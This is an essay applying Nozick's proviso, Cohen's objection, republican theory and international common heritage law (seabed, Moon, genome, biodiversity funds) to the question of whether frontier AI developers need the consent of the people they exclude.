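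The result also depends on whether we test one taking or all of them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism* points out that Nozick sometimes asked only whether the whole system of private property leaves anyone worse off than common use would, although his theory otherwise judges single acts. For AI, testing the whole system is more informative. Rival developers catch up so quickly that if any one of them had never existed, the excluded would be about as well off as they are now. Testing each company separately could therefore show that none had made anyone much poorer, even if all the companies together had made millions of people poorer.

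### Worse off than what

Nozick compared how the excluded fare with how they would have fared if the thing had stayed unowned and open to everyone. He admitted that the choice of baseline needed more work than he could give it. He also thought people would be so much poorer in such a world than in a society with private property that owners would breach the proviso only in a catastrophe. Since frontier models are made rather than found, his baseline for AI is roughly a world without them.

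Cohen (1986) objected in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* that this baseline is too easy to beat. He imagined two people, A and B, who live off common land. A fences nearly all the land and hires B for slightly more grain than B used to grow. A organises the work well, the harvest rises and A keeps most of the increase. B has more grain than before, so A has met Nozick's condition.

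But B might have organised the farm just as well and taken the larger share himself. Perhaps he held back only out of consideration for A. The two could also have farmed the land together or split it. Cohen saw no reason why B should accept a rule of "first come, first served". Nozick's condition is still met in another version, where B does all the organising and A contributes nothing except his title to the land.

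Cohen also observed that B now works under A's orders. He found it extraordinary that libertarians, who care so much about people running their own lives, tend to neglect this loss. He set the loss aside because he wanted to show that Nozick's test is too weak even if we count only grain.

An invented example shows how far apart the two baselines can be. Suppose the world has two groups, the developers and everyone else, and each would have an income of 10 without frontier AI. Shared control would produce less total income than exclusive control, but everyone else would receive far more.

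| Arrangement | Developers | Others | Total | Others' part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier AI | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Exclusive control | 100 | 11 | 111 | 10% |
| Shared control | 50 | 45 | 95 | 47% |

Under Nozick's baseline, exclusive control leaves the others better off by 1, so the developers did not need their consent, but under Cohen's it leaves them worse off by 34 than they could have been.

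The developers could use Cohen's argument against shared control, which would leave them 50 worse off. Cohen conceded that almost any economic system would fail a proviso this strong, because somebody would have done better under a different one. He saw more promise in the difference principle of the philosopher John Rawls, which compares the worst-off group under each system. That group has 10 without frontier AI, 11 under exclusive control and 45 under shared control, so shared control is best by that principle.

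Critics of the developers still have to defend the assumption that the others would get 45 under shared control. Nobody has run a frontier developer that way, and if shared control discouraged investment so much that the others got only 9, they would be better off under exclusive control.

The Chamberlens, who kept their obstetric forceps secret, would have passed Nozick's test because they left no mother worse off than if they had invented nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast them with Volvo, whose engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern three-point seat belt in 1959. Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent for free, and the belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. But Volvo could still make money by selling cars, whereas an AI developer that gave away its model would be giving away its main product.

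Even if the figure of 45 is right, it may not justify shared control. Exclusive control produces 111 in total, enough for the developers to give the excluded 34 and keep 66. Unless the transfer itself reduced output, the excluded would then have 45, the same as under shared control, and the developers would have 16 more. Comparing incomes therefore supports giving the excluded a share of the gains, but not a say in how AI is controlled. The case for giving them a say has to rest on some other loss, such as the one Cohen set aside.

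Now suppose that exclusive control leaves the others with 8 instead of 11, perhaps because data centres take river water that farmers used to draw freely. The developers now fail Nozick's test too, but they could pass it by paying 2 in compensation, which would leave them with 98. Bringing the others up to 45 would cost 37 and leave the developers with 63. If the others had instead fallen to 8 because AI undercut their wages, the developers would owe nothing under Nozick's rule about competition.

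Some versions of the proviso described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoid these comparisons. They require only that people keep enough resources to live well or to govern their own lives. A developer would breach such a rule by pushing people below that level or by withholding something they need to reach it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that most ordinary uses of AI are not yet necessary for meeting anyone's human rights, though they expect this could change. If they are right, people who merely lack access to frontier AI have little complaint under such a rule today.

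### How the excluded are faring

Nobody can observe what the world would be like without frontier AI, or with shared control of it, so real figures provide only indirect evidence for these tests.

People who use AI free or at low cost benefit in ways that income figures don't measure. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech he gave as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, Barr (2026) describes an experiment in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses. With AI they took 40% less time and the quality of their work rose by 18%. Those who had done worst without AI improved the most. So access can be valuable and can narrow gaps in skill. But the experiment didn't test who keeps the value, since an employee who finishes a report sooner may go home early or may be given more reports to write.

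In July 2026, Barr saw little evidence that AI had displaced workers across the US economy. He saw some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to enter certain occupations, and cited a study by Anthropic researchers. Economy-wide figures can easily miss this, because a firm can stop hiring graduates without dismissing anyone. They also can't show how many graduates firms would have hired without AI.

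Pay is also hard to interpret. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, reports that compensation rose 2.6% in the second quarter of 2026, and that the economist Gregory Daco estimated it was flat or slightly down after inflation. Oil prices drove much of that inflation, so weak real pay is poor evidence about AI's effects.

Labour's share of income has fallen more sharply. Workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year is on course to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929.

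Most of the fall happened too early for frontier AI to explain it. The share was 58% in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). About four fifths of the fall since 1980 had happened by that quarter, much of it before chatbots were good enough to sell. Daco attributes the productivity gains behind the recent split between pay and profits to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending.

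Labour's share fell by the remaining 1.8 percentage points in a single year, while companies were spending heavily on AI. The speed of the fall gives some reason to suspect AI, but the timing doesn't prove that AI was responsible. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that in November Barr listed three explanations researchers give for the long decline: technology has reduced the demand for workers, fewer companies dominate each industry, and workers have less bargaining power. AI could contribute to all three, but none of them depends on it. Barr added that part of the fall comes from a change in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital.

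Even if AI had caused the whole decline in labour's share, workers might not be poorer. In the invented example, exclusive control cuts the others' share of total income from 50% to 10%, but their income rises from 10 to 11. Labour's share is therefore weak evidence on whether Nozick's test is met, and somewhat better evidence on Cohen's. Axios reports a comparison like Cohen's, in which returning to labour's 1980 share would give employed Americans an average of $12,000 more a year. That figure assumes total income would be just as large, which defenders of exclusive control would dispute.

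Labour's share of income also doesn't separate the excluded from everyone else. Salaries at Anthropic count as labour income, while a retired teacher's dividends count as capital income. But most people own too little capital for this to matter much. In the Federal Reserve's latest survey of household finances, the wealthiest tenth of US households held nearly three quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half held about 2%, EconoTimes reports.

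Many people don't have access to AI. In another Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43% of US workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high school education or less. The gaps between countries are probably wider. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are available in most countries, but using them requires computing hardware and a reliable connection. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh put the number of people without internet access at two billion.

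Exclusive control didn't create these gaps, since someone without electricity couldn't run a frontier model even if its developer gave away the weights. Lacking access doesn't by itself make a person poorer than before, but AI can leave people worse off even if they never use it. A call-centre worker in Manila, for example, could lose her job to software that her employer's clients run in Texas. Dennis and colleagues cite analyses in which AI benefits rich countries sooner or more than poor ones, widening the gap between them.

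On present evidence, developers have probably not lowered most excluded people's incomes below Nozick's baseline, though some young job seekers may be exceptions. Cohen's comparison is unresolved because nobody knows what shared control would have produced.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

Income figures also leave out danger. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) considers what would follow if people built machines far more capable than themselves this century, at some risk of human extinction. Everyone alive would bear that risk, whether or not they had agreed to the project. The paper gives the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Since she would share the risk, fairness requires that she also receive a proportionate share of the benefits if things turn out well.

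Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the probable harm that someone else's activity exposes them to, especially where nobody could compensate them afterwards. For example, if a project gives each of a million people a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, and we value a life at $5 million, each person is owed $500. On average, about 100 of them would die and could not be compensated afterwards.

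The girl's claim comes from the danger and doesn't depend on a commons, so it isn't an objection to exclusive control as such. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access to AI could give dangerous abilities to more people, and Bostrom and colleagues fear that developers racing each other would neglect safety. She might be safer if one careful company kept its model to itself than if everyone had a copy.

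We often accept compensation in place of consent when risks are small and most people gain from the activity. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and the law makes drivers carry insurance to compensate people they injure. But pedestrians can vote for politicians who will lower the speed limit.

A risk of extinction is harder to compensate. If the girl receives her benefits only when things turn out well, she gets nothing if she is harmed. Her family might accept $500 because they are poor, while a richer family would refuse $5,000, and it would be odd to conclude that the danger matters less to her. The payment also depends on someone's estimate of the risk, and the people creating the risk have an interest in a low estimate. If the real chance of death is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the payment should be $50,000 instead of $500.

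These problems don't give every person a veto. Stopping AI development could also let people die of diseases that AI would have helped cure, and those people haven't consented to that either. Bostrom and colleagues add that making innovators pay for the harm they might do, without rewarding them for the good they do others, could give them worse incentives than doing neither. But somebody has to decide how much danger is acceptable, and the people who bear it have a strong claim to take part in that decision. Giving them a share of the profits doesn't remove that claim, because it doesn't make a dangerous system any safer.

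### Depending on a few decision-makers

Cohen's B had more grain than before but had to take orders from A. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call this kind of subjection domination. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will, even if he never does. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. The slave still has to hope that this will last and has every reason to keep the master in a good mood.

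By this standard, a benevolent developer can still wrong people who depend on it. After researchers objected, Anthropic dropped its policy of silently worsening some answers, but a republican would point out that the company remained free to adopt another like it. Governments can dominate people too, as when foreign users lost access to Fable 5 because of the June 2026 directive.

Whole countries may be in this position. Dennis and colleagues foresee that most countries could come to rely on foreign AI for growth and public services while having little influence over how companies develop it. They also warn that powerful states could use the benefits they share to pressure the recipients, so receiving a share can add to dependence. In the invented example, the others have an income of 45 whether control is shared or the developers hand over 34. But developers who pay voluntarily can stop,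 and if the law makes them pay, the others depend on a government being strong enough to enforce it and accountable to them.

Critics of republicanism such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that what matters is how likely interference is. Our neighbours could band together and overpower any one of us, but we don't usually feel enslaved by them. Competition also limits what a developer can do to its customers. A baker who refuses to sell someone bread has little power over her if there is another bakery across the street.

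This reply works well for someone who uses a chatbot to write letters and could switch to another or stop using one. It works less well for a hospital that needs the one model able to find certain flaws in its software, or for a country whose suppliers all answer to the same foreign government. It doesn't help with dangers to people who aren't customers, such as the girl in Azerbaijan, because they have no provider to leave.

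Bostrom and colleagues reach a related conclusion without relying on republican theory. They think most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a one in ten chance of power over ten lives. Nobody knows who will control the most advanced AI, so most people would gain from a guarantee that everyone keeps decent control over their own life and immediate surroundings. They also warn that automated surveillance and security could let a regime hold on to power without public support. The guarantee would protect people against the worst of that, but republicans ask for more, because people could be secure in their own homes and still have no say in how much danger a developer may expose them to.

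## Using common heritage law as a precedent

States have sometimes agreed that a resource belongs to everyone. Under the principle of common heritage in international law, nobody may appropriate certain areas and resources, and states must manage them for the benefit of all. This principle comes close to premises 1 and 3, and we can now judge it by more than fifty years of practice.

### Pardo and the seabed

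Manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps of metal ore, lie scattered over much of the deep Pacific floor. In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, told a committee of the General Assembly that they held enough copper for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with about 40 years for known reserves on land. Only a few countries were close to having the technology to collect the nodules, and Pardo predicted a scramble bigger than the colonial division of Africa and Asia. He proposed that states declare the seabed beyond national jurisdiction a common heritage and put an international agency in charge of it. He thought the agency could have $5 billion a year to spend on poor countries by 1975.

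Pardo's estimates were far too optimistic. Nobody has yet mined the international seabed commercially, so there have been no royalties to share. But he raised the matter before any company had opened a mine, so states could forbid appropriation without taking anything from anyone. A similar rule for AI would come after companies had built their models.

In 1970 the General Assembly declared the seabed and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. Nobody had defined the phrase, which made it easier to support. Many developing countries took it to mean something like joint ownership, so that no one could mine until everyone had agreed on a system. A year earlier they had passed a resolution against mining before such a system existed, over the opposition of many industrial countries. The United States voted for the 1970 declaration but maintained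 that companies could mine until a treaty came into force. So governments had voted for common ownership in at least two senses, and someone can similarly accept premises 1 and 3 while reading "common" differently in each.

### What the 1982 convention required

States partly defined "common heritage" in Part XI of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which they adopted in 1982. Under Article 136, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its minerals are the common heritage of mankind. Under Article 137, no state, company or person may claim any part of it, and states may not recognise such claims. All rights in the minerals belong to "mankind as a whole", and the International Seabed Authority, an organisation of the convention's member states, acts on mankind's behalf. Article 140 requires that mining benefit everyone, with particular regard for developing countries and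 for peoples who are not yet independent. Article 141 allows only peaceful uses of the seabed.

A company can still mine under a contract with the Authority if a member state sponsors it, and it then owns the nodules it brings up. But it must first find a site large enough for two mines and split it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority picks one part and reserves it for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority itself would run. The procedure works like one child cutting a cake and another choosing a piece. A company that offers parts worth 60 and 40 can expect to be left with the 40, so it does best to make them equal. As long as the Authority can interpret the survey data, nobody has to put a price on what the company owes. Setting that price was the main difficulty with Steiner's payments for land.

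The convention also required miners to sell the Enterprise the technology they used, on fair commercial terms, if it couldn't buy suitable equipment on the open market. An equivalent rule for AI would make a developer license its weights or training methods to a public body for a reasonable fee.

The conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, while Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. President Reagan objected to the technology rule, to limits on production and to a procedure that would let other members amend the mining rules later without the Senate's consent. Several industrial countries passed their own seabed mining laws and agreed not to license overlapping sites. By November 1993 sixty states had ratified the convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Nearly all of them were developing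 countries, and few could afford to collect the nodules that the convention would put under their control.

### What the industrial states got in 1994

The two sides settled in July 1994 on a further agreement, which kept Article 136 and replaced many of the rules for applying it.

| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise if the market does not supply it | The Enterprise buys it on the market or gets it through joint ventures |
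| The Enterprise's first mine | Member states provide the money | Member states have no duty to pay, and the Enterprise starts with joint ventures |
| Production | A ceiling protects countries with mines on land | No ceiling |
| Annual fee | $1 million from the start of the contract | Payable only once commercial production begins |
| Later changes to the mining system | Three quarters of members can bind the rest | This procedure no longer applies |

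The agreement also changed how the Authority's 36-member Council votes. If the members can't reach consensus on a matter of substance, a decision needs a two-thirds majority, and a majority within any one of several groups can block it. One group consists of four of the largest investors in seabed mining, and another of four major consumers of the metals. Three investor states can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support. The developing countries on the Council form another group with the same power.

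By the end of 1997 Britain, France, Germany, Japan, China and Russia had joined, and the convention now has about 170 parties. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but its Senate has never voted on joining.

Developing countries had conceded most of the terms that would have required industrial states to spend money or give up control. They may not have lost much, because metal prices were low and a right to buy mining technology is worth little when nobody is mining. In return, nearly every country able to mine accepted that it needed the Authority's permission. Developing countries also kept a say in the Council and the promise of a share of the benefits. The sequence is discouraging for AI, because the duty to transfer technology was among the first things that states able to mine demanded an end to, and that technology was worth far less than a frontier model is today.

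### The Moon

The Moon Agreement of 1979 applied common heritage to the Moon and the other bodies of the solar system. *On the common heritage of mankind principle in space* (2023) identifies the principle's basic elements as non-appropriation, non-property and an international regime for exploiting the resources. Under Article 11, the parties promise to set up that regime when exploitation is about to become feasible. They must then share the benefits, considering both the needs of developing countries and the efforts of those who explored. Article 11 doesn't specify how much weight each consideration gets.

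Only seventeen states are parties to the Moon Agreement. They include Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands, but not the United States, Russia or China, the three countries that have launched people into orbit on their own rockets. There were eighteen parties until Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024.

Countries interested in space mining wrote their own rules. All the major space powers had already accepted the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars any nation from appropriating the Moon by claiming sovereignty over it, using it or occupying it. In 2015 the United States nevertheless gave its citizens the legal right to own what they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for exploring the Moon. The signatories affirm that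 extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. About 60 states had signed by early 2026, including Saudi Arabia and several remaining parties to the Moon Agreement.

On this view, the Moon is like the high seas, which no state owns but where anyone may keep the fish they catch. The comparison is weaker for resources that don't replenish themselves, such as the ice in certain cold craters near the lunar poles, which could supply water and fuel. If a company may keep all the ice it digs up from the best crater, it has little need to own the crater.

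### Seabed mining under American law

The United States has always treated nodules much as the Accords treat lunar ice. Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980 as a stopgap until a treaty it could accept came into force. The Act disclaims American sovereignty over the seabed but lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration license American companies to mine it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had been exploring under contracts with the Authority, applied under the Act through its American subsidiary.

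Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, replied that the ban on mining outside the convention's system binds all states, including those that never joined. Her argument relies on customary law, which binds states because they have long followed its rules as law. She has some evidence, since no state voted against the 1970 declaration and about 170 parties have accepted the convention. But a country that objects to a customary rule while the rule is forming is usually not bound by it, and the United States has claimed throughout that it is free to mine.

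NOAA has moved ahead with seabed mining applications. Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026) reports that another firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., announced in June 2026 that its application had passed an early check for "substantial compliance". NOAA later certified The Metals Company's application to explore, and two conservation groups sued on 30 September. They complain that the agency published neither its studies of the environmental effects nor its evidence that the company qualifies, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The groups are demanding the say that American law gives the public. In November The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on both its exploration licence and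 its commercial mining permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

Also in November, the administration awarded its first leases for seabed exploration in American federal waters. According to *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026), a private company had bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. The common heritage principle doesn't restrict these leases because it applies only beyond national jurisdiction.

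An American licence for the international seabed imposes a narrower duty than premise 2 describes. It excludes other Americans and the citizens of any country with a reciprocal arrangement, but a Chinese company with a contract from the Authority would have no duty under it. The licence holder also depends on firms in countries that accept the convention. The Metals Company's plans, for example, rely on a ship owned by Allseas, a contractor based in Switzerland, which is a party to the convention. If such countries enforce the duty not to recognise claims made outside the convention, they can make unilateral mining harder and more expensive, though they can't forbid it.

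### The human genome

When one party takes nodules or ice, less is left for others, whereas most of what people want from a frontier developer is information, which many can use at once. UNESCO considered a resource of this kind, the human genome, in its 1997 Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights. Under Article 1, the genome is the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense". Earlier drafts had used the stronger term "common heritage of humanity", which, taken literally, might have given everyone a claim on things inside each person's body.

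Article 4 adds that the genome "in its natural state" should not give rise to financial gains. This allows companies to profit from tests and drugs they develop from it, and the declaration isn't binding. The American patent office continued to grant patents on genes that scientists had isolated from the body until 2013, when the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about two genes linked to breast cancer, that isolating a gene isn't inventing it. The judges relied on an old exception in American patent law for products of nature. They also held that synthetic DNA which doesn't occur in nature can qualify for a patent. They were distinguishing what people find from what they make, and model weights are something people make.

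The scientists who sequenced the genome did more to keep it open than UNESCO did. At a 1996 meeting in Bermuda, the leaders of the public Human Genome Project agreed to publish new stretches of sequence within about a day of reading them. The agencies paying for the work backed the policy, so laboratories that wanted public money had to follow it. No public agency has comparable influence over frontier AI, because private investors pay for most of the training.

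### From free access to sovereign control

In a non-binding undertaking of 1983, governments called plant genetic resources a heritage of mankind that should be available without restriction. A seed company could collect a hardy wheat from Ethiopian farmers for free, breed an improved variety from it and claim exclusive rights to the new variety. Many developing countries concluded that free access mainly benefited firms with laboratories.

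They secured a different rule in the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises each state's sovereign rights over its own biological resources. Anyone who wants to collect a plant needs the prior informed consent of the country it grows in, and the two sides negotiate how to share the benefits. A country can refuse, so the excluded got a veto, but each government holds it only over resources in its own territory, and humanity as a whole has no veto.

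Cheap sequencing made this veto easy to avoid. Once a scientist has put an organism's genetic code in a public database, a company anywhere can download the sequence, which diplomats call digital sequence information, without obtaining the organism or asking anyone's permission. Because the databases mix sequences from all over the world, a drug may draw on thousands of them, and tracing each one to its source is rarely practical. AI developers face the same difficulty with training text.

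Countries have responded in two ways. The first is the high seas treaty, which covers marine life beyond national jurisdiction and came into force in January 2026. Its principles include both common heritage and the freedom of scientific research. Researchers collecting organisms must give notice through a public clearing house, but they don't need permission. Each developed country pays into a special fund half as much as it contributes to the treaty's budget, until the parties agree on how to charge for commercial use. If they can't reach consensus, three quarters of those voting can decide, but any party may then delay the charges for itself by up to four years.

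### The Cali Fund

The second response is the Cali Fund, which countries created under the Convention on Biological Diversity in 2024 and opened in February 2025. The convention's *Guide to the Cali Fund* (2026) describes the fund as part of a multilateral mechanism, in which companies pay into a common pool instead of negotiating with each country of origin. The suggested rate is 1% of a company's profits or 0.1% of its revenue. Half the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

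The fund is aimed at large companies in industries that use sequence data. A company counts as large if its three-year averages exceed two of three thresholds ($20 million in assets, $50 million in turnover and $5 million in profit), the French outlet Inf'OGM reports. The listed industries include drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding, as well as AI services related to sequence data, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental treaties. A company that sells a protein-designing model trained on public sequences is a plausible payer, more so than one whose chatbot occasionally answers questions about genes.

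UN officials hoped the Cali Fund would raise $1 billion to $10 billion a year. By the end of 2025 it had received $1,000, all from a British firm called TierraViva AI, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026). After $7 in interest and a $10 administrative fee, the fund's balance was $997. A spokesperson for the convention said the payment proved that the fund was "fully operational", according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. By October 2026 two more companies had paid, bringing the total to $7,085, and two others had pledged a total of $3,571, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

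Payment is voluntary, and no country has a law that rewards or requires it, so a company that pays bears a cost that its competitors can avoid. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) describes a submission in which the drug industry's international federation called the rates "commercially unrealistic" and asked that companies be free to choose their own. The federation also wanted a guarantee that payments to the fund would replace whatever national laws require. That request is easier to defend, since a company could otherwise pay twice for the same data.

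Countries discussed the fund again at a summit in Yerevan in October 2026. The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, reaffirmed the suggested rates and states' sovereign rights, and proposed a working group to develop the system further. The draft would also let the fund start paying out early once it held $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received. Countries approved all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), and will meet next in 2028.

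Even full payment would give each person very little. An AI company with $50 billion in revenue would owe $50 million at the 0.1% rate, or less than a cent per person. If it could choose to pay on profits instead and was making a loss, it would owe nothing. Dividing the money is also contentious. A formula that favoured the places where genetic data comes from would send nearly half of it to wealthy research economies and 6.4% to African states.

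### Extending the principle to AI

Khong and Mon (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind*, propose treating datasets, the algorithms applied to them and the resulting models as common heritage. These components of AI would form an "intellectual common", and certain AI technologies would be free of intellectual property rights so that more people could experiment with them and build on them. Khong and Mon discuss open access and open data licensing as possible ways to do this.

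Their proposal has more in common with the 1983 undertaking on plants than with the seabed regime, because it emphasises freedom to use things over an authority that grants permission and collects payment. It would help people who have data and computing power but fear a lawsuit. It would do less about frontier weights, which developers protect mainly by secrecy, because cancelling a patent or copyright doesn't oblige anyone to publish a file. If developers did have to publish their weights, the companies with the most chips would be best placed to profit, as the seed companies were.

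Lawyers usually find five elements in common heritage, and some fit AI better than others. The ban on appropriation applies to the seabed and the nodules lying on it, but not to nodules that a miner has lawfully collected. By analogy, nobody could claim exclusive rights in general training methods or the stock of public text, but a developer could own a model it had made from them. The seabed negotiators also allowed companies that had spent at least $30 million on exploration by 1983 to register as pioneers and get priority for their sites. A common heritage rule that confiscated existing models would be much harsher than the seabed precedent.

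Common management of AI would need an institution that can keep up with the technology. By 2025 the International Seabed Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts, and its members had spent roughly a decade negotiating rules for commercial mining without finishing them. Delay matters less for seabed mineral nodules, which grow a few millimetres in a million years. An AI authority that moved at this pace would be making rules for models that developers had already retired. It might do better to manage the parts of AI that change more slowly, such as large computing clusters.

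The rule for sharing seabed sites would be fairly easy to adapt to computing clusters. It could require a developer that wants to build one cluster to plan two of equal value and let a public body choose one to keep. This would be expensive because the developer would be giving up hardware that someone had to pay for, whereas a mining company gives up ground it has only surveyed. Model weights don't need dividing because many parties can use copies at once, but a developer would still lose income if the holder of a copy competed with it.

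Common heritage law's requirement of peaceful use is hard to apply to AI. States accepted it for the seabed partly because few of them had military plans there that it would disrupt, and it still let them place listening devices there to track submarines. Armed forces already use AI, however, and a model that finds software flaws for a hospital can also find them for an attacker. Compliance would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can distinguish mining equipment from a weapon on the seabed but can't tell what a model is for by examining its weights.

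The last element is preservation for later generations. Running a model doesn't wear it out, but developers retire models and could delete them. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, though it didn't promise to share them. Later generations have more at stake in what AI could permanently damage, including the supply of reliable human writing and, on some views, humanity's survival. The duty to protect the marine environment under Article 145 is a better model for preventing such damage than the rules on sharing, and a similar duty for AI would apply equally to a developer that gave its profits away.

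### Global public goods

Diplomats more often call AI a global public good, or say it should become one. Chinese leaders use similar language. In November 2025, Xi Jinping told a summit of Pacific economies that AI should be a public good for the international community. The term "public good" sounds like "common heritage" but implies much weaker obligations for whoever controls the technology.

In economics, a public good is non-rival and non-excludable, and a global public good has these properties across borders, as a stable climate does. Frontier models don't qualify because they are excludable. When diplomats call AI a global public good, they usually mean that its benefits should reach every country. Common heritage also concerns who may claim a thing and who decides about it.

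The satellite navigation system GPS gave people outside the United States access to a global public good but no say in how it was run. Anyone with a receiver can use the signal free of charge, and billions of people do. But the American military runs the system, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. China, Russia and the European Union built their own systems, partly to avoid depending on American decisions.

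"Digital public good" is a narrower term, which the United Nations University uses for open digital solutions that support the UN's development goals, respect privacy and applicable laws, and are designed to do no harm. It says AI can't be assessed like ordinary open-source software, since an AI system also depends on training data, weights, documentation and computing infrastructure. A developer can choose to meet these criteria and then stop with its next model, whereas a mining company can't opt out of Part XI while its home state remains a party.

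Writers sometimes confuse common heritage with freedom of the high seas. LiveLaw's *Human Rights In The Age Of Algorithms* argues for AI as a global public good, citing the high seas as a shared heritage of mankind. In law, the high seas are open to the ships of every state, and common heritage applies only to the minerals on the seabed below. The seabed is the better precedent for giving the excluded a share or a voice, because freedom of the high seas has mostly favoured countries with large fleets.

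### AI companies inside states

Common heritage law has applied mainly to places beyond any state's territory, but frontier AI developers operate inside states, chiefly the United States. The biodiversity convention gave countries control over valuable resources inside their borders. A government could cite this precedent to defend its authority over AI, such as the authority the United States used in its June 2026 directive to Anthropic.

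The Law of the Sea Convention does contain one rule for sharing what a state controls. Where a continental shelf extends more than 200 nautical miles from the coast, the coastal state has exclusive rights to the oil and minerals beyond that limit, but Article 82 requires it to pay part of their value through the Authority, for distribution to other parties. Payment starts at 1% of the value of production in the sixth year and rises by one percentage point a year to 7% in the twelfth. For a field producing $1 billion of oil a year, the state would owe nothing for the first five years, $10 million in the sixth and $70 million a year from the twelfth.

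Article 82 is a closer precedent for AI than the rules for the international seabed, because it leaves the state in control and gives others a share of the gains without a veto or any say in decisions. Its timetable would need to change, because developers typically retire a model long before its sixth year, and a charge on each model that began then would raise almost nothing. Coastal states accepted Article 82 in exchange for recognition of their rights over the outer shelf. The United States already has authority over the companies on its territory, so it would want something else in return.

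### Who had to agree

Only governments gave consent in these regimes. Neither the 1970 declaration nor the 1982 convention required them to ask their citizens, and some of the governments that spoke for "mankind as a whole" had never held a free election. A United Nations council signed the convention for Namibia because South Africa still occupied the country. Treating states as representatives avoids having to ask billions of people, but it leaves open whether people whose governments ignore them have consented.

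A treaty also binds only the states that accept it, unless its rules have become customary law. This gave the countries able to take a resource far more power than the countries they would exclude. When industrial states stayed out of the seabed convention, developing countries rewrote it to suit them. When the space powers stayed out of the Moon Agreement, it remained in force only among states that could not mine the Moon by themselves. Drug companies never had to join the Cali Fund, and hardly any have paid. The excluded could not stop a taker in any of these cases by refusing consent, but a taker could usually stop the scheme, or leave it with little money, by refusing to take part.

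The law probably had some effect on states able to mine the deep seabed. China, Japan, Germany and Russia have sponsored exploration through the Authority since they joined, and none has licensed commercial mining outside it. But until recently deep-sea mining looked unprofitable, so they gave up little by holding back. Frontier AI already earns its developers billions of dollars a year, so a government that agreed to treat it as common heritage would have something to give up immediately.

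## Working out whose consent would count

If the four-premise argument succeeds, developers need the consent of the people they exclude. On the strictest reading, every one of them must agree.

If each of n people agrees independently with probability p, the chance that they all agree is pⁿ. If p is 99.9%, which is far more support than real proposals get, a group of 1,000 people would agree unanimously about 37% of the time, and a group of 10,000 about once in 22,000 tries. For eight billion people, the chance is one in a number with about 3.5 million digits.

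Real people influence one another, so wide agreement is more likely than this formula suggests. But unanimity among eight billion people still fails if one person refuses. Of 10,000 people who each agree with probability 99.9%, about ten will refuse on average, so a rule that required only 99% support would almost always succeed, though the few who refuse would lose their veto. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed a rule of this kind for taxes in 1896, suggesting majorities of three quarters or more.

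### Hold-outs

Some people refuse a plan they like because they want a higher price for agreeing to it. Suppose a railway needs ten farms, each worth 5 to its owner. The finished line will be worth 100, but it will be worth nothing if any farm is missing. The railway buys nine farms for 45 and could resell them for the same amount. The last owner can then demand up to 55 for a farm worth 5, which would give him the project's entire gain of 50. Every owner would prefer to sell last, so the railway may never get started.

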